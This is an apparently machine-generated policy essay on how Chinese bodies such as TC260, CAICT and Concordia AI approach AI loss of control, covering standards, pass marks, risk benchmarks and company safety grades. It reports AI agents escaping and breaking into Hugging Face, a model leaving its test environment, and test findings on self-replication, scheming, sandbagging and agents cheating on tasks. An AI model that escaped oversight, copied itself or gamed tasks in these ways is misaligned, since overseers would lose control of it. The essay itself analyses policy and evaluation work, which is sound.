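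If low counts as 1 and extremely serious as 5, A's levels average 1.8 and B's average 2.2. Averaging would have given the agent a moderate grade from both assessors and hidden the danger that worries B. Using the highest level as the overall grade is more cautious, but that grade can then depend entirely on the risk that assessors understand least. Under the January guide, the waterworks and its contractors would need a higher maturity level if B is right.

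China Briefing reports no probability bands like those in IEC 61508. Such bands would settle part of the dispute. For example, TC260 could class any risk to a whole city's water as major if its probability is above one in 10,000 a year. The assessors would still disagree about the agent, but they would know whether each estimate was above that threshold.

Companies can also aim for a particular grade, and China Briefing advises them to design their products around a target level. The waterworks could have an engineer approve every change in the chlorine dose and describe the task as decision support instead of autonomous control. This would help if the engineer checked each change, but it would help very little if 200 requests arrived per shift and the engineer approved them all unread.

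The standard will probably be a recommended one. China Briefing expects it to have some force anyway, because regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws, and state-owned enterprises may require conformity when they buy AI systems.

### The new working group and the rules for agents

TC260 announced WG9, a working group for AI safety standards, on 20 March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. WG9 met again in July at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) announced that AI safety standards for six fields would soon be open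 for public comment.

WG9 is the best evidence that the frameworks gave someone a mandate. Its members include Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and so has a strong interest in extreme risks. But a count of 16 proposals doesn't show that any concern loss of control. China had nearly 200 "key" AI standards by August 2026 (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). In July, TC260 was looking for people to draft documents on finance, health care and broadcasting, and drafters in those fields will probably care more about errors and privacy than about AI that copies itself.

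The frameworks probably did not cause the interest in agents either. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* attributes a surge of attention in early 2026 to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that prompted several warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities. TC260 would probably have had to deal with agents even if it had never written about AI seizing power.

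That spring, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the report is about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends constraints on agents' autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a system, which come closer to addressing loss of control. The list of priority standards begins with a general security framework for agents and includes a standard on testing and evaluation, which would be a natural place for a shutdown test.

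In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The phrase could mean either that a machine malfunctions or that people can no longer manage it, the two meanings Tsinghua CISS found in Chinese writing. The Straits Times reports that the agencies want developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A duty to get better sets no minimum level, so a company that blocked 50% of improper actions last year and 51% this year would meet it.

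In July 2026, the Chinese authorities approved a project to write a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents, according to ITBear's *智能体安全新国标立项* (2026), an article on a technology news site. The article describes the project's aims as preventing systemic risks in the agent industry and protecting cybersecurity and data security. If the drafters keep to the usual 24 months, the text is due around July 2028. It could be the first Chinese standard to set a binding limit on loss of control, though its stated aims don't require one.

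China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is building a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts for the work in July 2026. The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Value alignment could include obedience to human commands, but in China it often means agreement with official values. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2025 standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654. If the ministry has adopted that list, the risks are about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

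| Document | Does loss of control appear? | Is there a pass or fail test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft standards plan, January 2025 | Only indirectly, through ethical risks | No |
| Emergency guide, September 2025 | No | No |
| Draft guide to safe use, January 2026 | Yes, in a principle and in shutdown measures | No |
| WG9's 16 proposals, May 2026 | Unclear | None reported |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Yes, as "operational loss of control" | None reported |
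| Draft grading standard, July 2026 | Probably, in its list of risks | None reported |
| MIIT benchmark, July 2026 | Not among the six dimensions | None reported |

### Where TC260 does set pass marks

GB/T 45654 grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, which set numerical tests for models. A provider had to ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. It also had to ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, such as requests for illegal content, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. To keep providers from making their models refuse everything, TC260 also required at least 300 harmless questions, of which the model could refuse no more than 5%.

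In the same document, seven months before publishing its first framework, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It gave no number for any of these risks, although it did for the other kind of risk in the document.

The labelling standard is even more exact. A text label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, so a 1,000-by-1,500-pixel picture needs letters at least 50 pixels high. In a video, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. This standard has been mandatory since 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, so it has completed all four steps of codification.

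TC260 needed a pass mark for chatbots and chose a round number, although no theory shows that a chatbot becomes safe for society when 90% of its answers are acceptable. This weakens the idea that TC260 gives no number for loss of control because scientists haven't established one.

TC260 needed a pass mark because a binding rule already required companies to pass an assessment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that, since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Similarly, once the CAC made the labels compulsory, companies had to know how large to make them. China does not require anyone to assess loss of control before releasing a model, so companies do not need TC260 to define a pass mark for it.

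On this account, the four steps don't have to come in order. In both cases where TC260 specified numbers, a legal duty came before or with the measurement. The United States similarly made nuclear licences compulsory decades before it set numerical safety goals. The planned mandatory standard on agents may therefore do more to produce a measurable limit than a fourth framework would.

A numerical limit is still harder to choose for loss of control than for bad answers. A regulator can tolerate 100 bad answers out of 1,000, but could hardly tolerate ignored shutdown commands at the same rate. The sample would also have to be much larger than 300, and a model that hides its behaviour from evaluators might still pass.

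Chinese researchers have at least begun to build tests. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 models in realistic situations where copying themselves would be useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China. The researchers separately assessed whether a model recognised a need to act, formed the intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had served its purpose. A standards committee could use this test but would have to decide which of the four stages counts as a failure. The frameworks may have helped justify such research, though laboratories in other countries were also studying self-replication.

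### A medium-to-low priority

Chinese state bodies differ on how urgent loss of control is. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, published an AI safety report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term and thought the technology was immature.

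CAICT ranked data leaks by chatbots in certain industries higher than loss of control, at medium, even though it rated them less severe. Any method that gives a lot of weight to near-term likelihood will rank rare disasters low. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The ranking is also a year old. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the next month Kimi K3 got out of its British test environment. CAICT might well score likelihood and maturity higher if it used the same method today.

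CAICT has shown more interest in risks that it can already measure. For the same report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. CAICT rated two of the models high risk. It also observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

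The CAC itself softened a duty of human control when it made a rule binding. In December 2025, it proposed that companies offering AI companions must have a person take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final regulation of April 2026 requires only "necessary intervention measures", such as offering help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, the original duty would have been hard for companies to carry out at scale. Companion chatbots are very different from runaway AI, but the change illustrates why principles are easier to adopt than duties. A company can accept the principle of human control without paying staff to take over conversations.

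### The safety standards announced in November 2026

In early November 2026, English-language news reports described new Chinese safety standards as protection against AI escaping human control. China announced the plans on 3 November at a press conference at the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang also said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law.

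In the remarks the newspaper reports, Wang didn't mention loss of control or give any limits or dates. He talked about job losses, deepfakes, discrimination by algorithms and leaks of private data. The closest he came to human control was a phrase about regulating the "boundary between humans and machines", which referred to addiction and emotional dependence. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that TC260's warnings are about to become binding.

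Some of the plans could still help produce measurable standards. Wang wants companies to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents, which would give regulators the data they lack on how often models resist control. Wang also promised transparent and predictable requirements, and a company can hardly predict how a regulator will apply a rule that has no threshold. But the government intends to review its rules regularly and change those that no longer fit, so any threshold might not last long.

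### Human control in diplomacy

Chinese diplomats also call for human control of AI when discussing risks other than runaway AI. At the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to remain under human control at all times, while warning mainly about autonomous weapons and terrorists. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the same meeting that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

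In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't include a test for compliance, which probably made it easier to reach but left each side without a way to check on the other.

AI was due to be a prominent subject in talks between the Chinese and American governments in September 2026. The day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also attacked Anthropic's call to slow down AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, even though Beijing itself describes loss of control as a danger to all humanity.

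Wang took a more cooperative line at the press conference in November, when China was due to host the APEC leaders' meeting with AI on the agenda. According to 财闻's *国家发改委* (2026), Wang pointed to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them. This may have been the break-in at Hugging Face, which used a model from Z.AI to investigate. Wang proposed that countries study safety standards together and coordinate their warnings and responses. An agreement on warnings would need a common rule for which incidents to report, so it could lead to a shared threshold sooner than a general promise of human control would.

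China's work on international standards is less ambitious on loss of control. In November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). The agency singled out a guideline on generative AI risks, written with several other countries, and named deepfakes and model "poisoning" as the risks it addresses. If this is TS 25568, the specification that SC 42 is preparing, then China is promoting it abroad without mentioning loss of control, which TC260 has warned about at home since 2024.

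## Whether developers behave differently under a declaration

Two years after TC260 first warned about loss of control, there is little sign that Chinese developers have become more careful about it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no published policy on catastrophic risk, and independent tests show no clear divide between Chinese and foreign models. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has set red lines and run tests against them, but no company is required to use either. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't seem to have had more effect, since the certified companies that have thresholds for catastrophic risk wrote them separately from the certification.

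### What the timing can prove

Ideally, a researcher would show the declaration to half of China's developers and compare them with the other half. But TC260 published its frameworks for everyone at once, so the nearest comparison group is foreign developers, who work under different laws and serve different customers.

Nobody appears to have published data on how often Chinese and foreign models stopped when instructed to, before and after TC260 released Framework 2.0. If, for example, the rate for Chinese models rose from 95% to 98% and the rate for foreign models rose by the same amount, the framework probably contributed little. If foreign models stayed at 95%, the framework would be a more likely cause, but a new training method that spread among Chinese laboratories could have had the same effect.

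A lack of improvement would also be hard to interpret. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so a developer that doubled its safety work might only have kept the risk at the same level.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

The most useful test results come from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from many companies on common tests, so a developer can't improve its result by publishing a better policy. Concordia is in contact with both Chinese and American developers. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a visit to OpenAI's headquarters that October.

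*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The report covered 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. That is a small sample of companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone, though most are probably too weak to matter for catastrophic risk.

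Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which reflects how well its safeguards work and how safely it behaves. It also calculates a risk index for each of the four risks. The highest loss-of-control index for any model rose 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

A rise like that can come from greater capability alone, even if developers are as careful as before. A simplified index might multiply a model's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails. A model that scores 40 for capability and fails 30% of the tests would have an index of 12. If its successor scores 60 and also fails 30%, the index rises by 50%, to 18. Similarly, Concordia found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

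The 50% figure is also a cumulative maximum, so it can never fall, and one reckless developer could raise it even while the other 14 improved. It is therefore very weak evidence about the average Chinese company.

Concordia's evidence on loss of control includes results from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures a model to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives without pressure. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% of all models tested scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The link to loss of control is indirect, since a perfectly honest model could still openly refuse to shut down.

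### Chinese and foreign models in the tests

Concordia's results do not divide neatly by country:

- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four domains.
- Models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, and Alibaba's Qwen models, had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines.
- Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biological risk.
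- Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in loss-of-control risk.

The declines at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax came in roughly the year after TC260's Framework 1.0, but the timing doesn't establish that the framework caused them. Tencent was subject to the same framework and moved in the opposite direction on biological risk. The reported declines also don't include loss of control.

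Later results are less encouraging. In May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's first-quarter report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. TC260's governing principle on preventing loss of control had been in place for months by then. If it had strongly influenced Chinese developers, one might expect at least their models to have improved on this risk.

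The split has another plausible cause. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about nerve gas, and customers and regulators can easily see when the model fails to refuse. Developers have fewer established ways to keep a model under control, and a declaration can't make them adopt safeguards that don't exist yet. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored published company policies, found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies typically describing open research directions instead.

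Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests or the scale in the new version could explain some of the rise, but real increases in capability are also a likely cause, given how quickly models improved that year. Either way, developers don't have to stop when their models cross a threshold set by a private safety group.

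Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, one of the 20 models tested, cheated in 8% of runs. The test is classed under loss of control, although an agent that cheats on a task may still obey a command to stop.

### The Shanghai framework and its coloured lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further than TC260 in July 2025, when they published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning indicator, and a red line is an intolerable threshold. Together they divide models into three zones:

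| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

TC260's frameworks have no comparable rule that connects a test result to a decision to stop.

The laboratory tests models for seven kinds of risk, four of which bear fairly directly on loss of control: scheming, AI research outside intended control, self-replication, and collusion between agents. According to AI45Lab, the group behind the framework's updates, the scheming tests cover dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation). The self-replication tests measure both whether a model can copy itself and whether it tends to do so.

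The yellow lines are easier to measure, because a laboratory can count successful copies or dishonest answers and compare the result with a set level. In their first round of tests, the researchers found no model above the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said they would need to analyze the threats in more detail.

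No model crossed a red line, but reaching that conclusion takes more judgement than scoring a benchmark. The framework covers deployment settings, threat sources and model capabilities, and a benchmark directly measures only capabilities. Two evaluators could agree that a model copies itself in 30 out of 100 trials and still disagree about whether the copies could survive outside the laboratory.

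The laboratory later found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's data with falsehoods could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company could therefore test a model, retrain it on slightly worse data and release a version considerably less honest than the one that passed.

TC260 deserves little credit for this work, because the Shanghai framework came out two months before TC260 made loss of control a governing principle. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the work builds on global best practices and that the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Framework 1.0 may have made the project easier to justify to officials, but the methods came largely from abroad.

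The framework is not a national standard of any grade. Shanghai AI Laboratory has government support and trains its own advanced models, so it has the skills to evaluate its competitors but also an interest in the result. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, find little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. If the laboratory placed a DeepSeek model in the red zone, DeepSeek could still release it unless a regulator intervened.

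*AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness to its AI Safety Benchmark. This is better evidence of official interest than of company conduct, because a developer that scores badly does not have to change anything.

### What Chinese companies have promised and published

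In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. AI Frontiers found that the text closely mirrors the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit that May. The signatories were therefore adopting an international model, though TC260's Framework 1.0, released three months before they signed, may have made them more willing to do so.

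The promises have led to little. DeepSeek was absent when companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025. AI Frontiers also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy elsewhere too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies on catastrophic risk. The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China.

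In the most detailed outside review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, so the reviewers had no thresholds to assess.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
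| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | F |

On the institute's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4, the three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American-owned ones 1.78. Scores fell between the editions for two of the three Chinese companies and two of the five American ones, so the trend doesn't suggest that Framework 2.0 helped. Mistral scored lowest even though it is subject to the EU's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on loss of control. However, the European Commission could not yet enforce those duties when the institute finished collecting evidence in June.

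The reviewers found that Z.ai was more open than the other two Chinese companies and had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. They also found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai had also shared more about how it assesses risk, as had xAI, which is not under Chinese regulation.

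The grades are hard to use as evidence about declarations because, according to the institute, the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A stricter framework from TC260 could therefore raise DeepSeek's grade before DeepSeek changed anything.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, which may make its reviewers strict. But this is unlikely to affect the basic finding, since anyone can check whether a company has published a policy.

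A published policy with numbers can still be weak. The 2025 edition credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but found no explanation of what the company would do after crossing one. In its August 2025 framework, xAI limited loss-of-control risk by requiring a model's rate of lying on MASK to stay below 50%, which is measurable but very generous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

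Chinese developers are more willing to put their names to general warnings. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which lists loss of control among catastrophic risks. It recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping the option to shut a system down. But it leaves others to set the thresholds, and it carries a note that the text does not represent any contributor's position.

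### Safety as compliance

Conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 suggest why the frameworks have had so little visible effect. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. They largely did not prioritize loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

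If that is right, developers should change little under a voluntary principle but could change a lot under a binding test. A laboratory that is good at meeting China's pass marks for chatbots might handle a mandatory shutdown test well, even if it had never worried about losing control of AI.

The evidence consists of conversations with mostly unnamed people, some of whom were arguing for a position. Several told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with too little computing power for safety testing. That could well be true, but Chinese companies also want the US government to lift the restrictions for commercial reasons.

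Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more favourable, describing a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025 and a growing network of laboratories, standards bodies and evaluators. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mainly describing institutes that study AI, while Graylin was mainly describing companies that sell it, and only the companies decide whether to release a model.

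Some companies changed their practices in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and work at DeepSeek to stop agents from gaming their rewards. Moonshot said that removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. TC260 often recommends filtering training data, so Moonshot's step is at least in line with the frameworks.

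Framework 3.0 is an unlikely cause of these changes. Concordia reported the staged release of GLM-5.3 on 10 September, four days before TC260 published the framework. That summer's incidents, such as the Kimi K3 escape that The Straits Times reported, are a more obvious cause. Moonshot's change also concerns what users might do with a model, and would not necessarily make it easier to stop.

### Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001

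Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 offer a comparison because they have accepted a standard that doesn't cover loss of control. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks that its management system meets the standard's requirements. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Both Amazon and Anthropic also have thresholds for catastrophic risk, so it matters whether the thresholds or the certification came first.

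Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before ISO/IEC published the standard, so the policy's thresholds can't have come from certification.

The dates alone settle less in Amazon's case, because it published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, three months after the certificate. Amazon's promise of such a framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is a much better explanation than the certificate. The certificate covered four cloud services, including one that extracts text from documents and another that transcribes speech, while the framework is about Amazon's most capable models.

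Certification doesn't seem to stop a developer from weakening a threshold either. Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause development in version 3.0 of its policy in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want it to reverse the change. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally last three years, so Anthropic was presumably still certified when it made the change. An auditor would have had little reason to object, since the company sets its own criteria.

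Anthropic also has the highest grade for safety frameworks in the 2026 index. A company that already writes down its safety procedures will find an audit easier to pass, so the grade doesn't show that certification helped. Certification may still have improved things outsiders can't see, such as who has to sign off on a decision.

### Differences in capability and disclosure

A model that can't operate a server won't copy itself, so it can look as safe as a capable model that refuses to try. When its successor learns to operate servers, the measured risk will jump even if the developer's attitude to safety hasn't changed. Chinese developers have often been some months behind the American leaders, so a comparison on a single date partly measures how capable each company's models are.

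Comparing models with similar capability scores would help. Concordia found that open-weight models, which include many of the best Chinese ones, were generally about as capable and safe as proprietary models, apart from lower scores on biological risks. But the very best models were mostly proprietary, which leaves few Chinese models to compare with the top American ones, where loss of control is most worrying.

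California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and China has no equivalent requirement. Two companies could therefore follow the same internal rules and get very different grades because only one had to publish them. The Future of Life Institute tried to fill such gaps with a survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios. Unpublished policies could explain part of the low Chinese grades, though Graylin's conversations give little reason to think that the Chinese laboratories have detailed, unpublished plans for loss of control.

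Because TC260's frameworks are voluntary, nobody has to record whether a company follows them either. A developer that installed a better shutdown mechanism because of Framework 2.0 would have no form for reporting it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Xi's speech, the summer's incidents and Framework 3.0. If Chinese companies publish safety policies in the coming months, it will be very hard to tell which of these three led them to do so.
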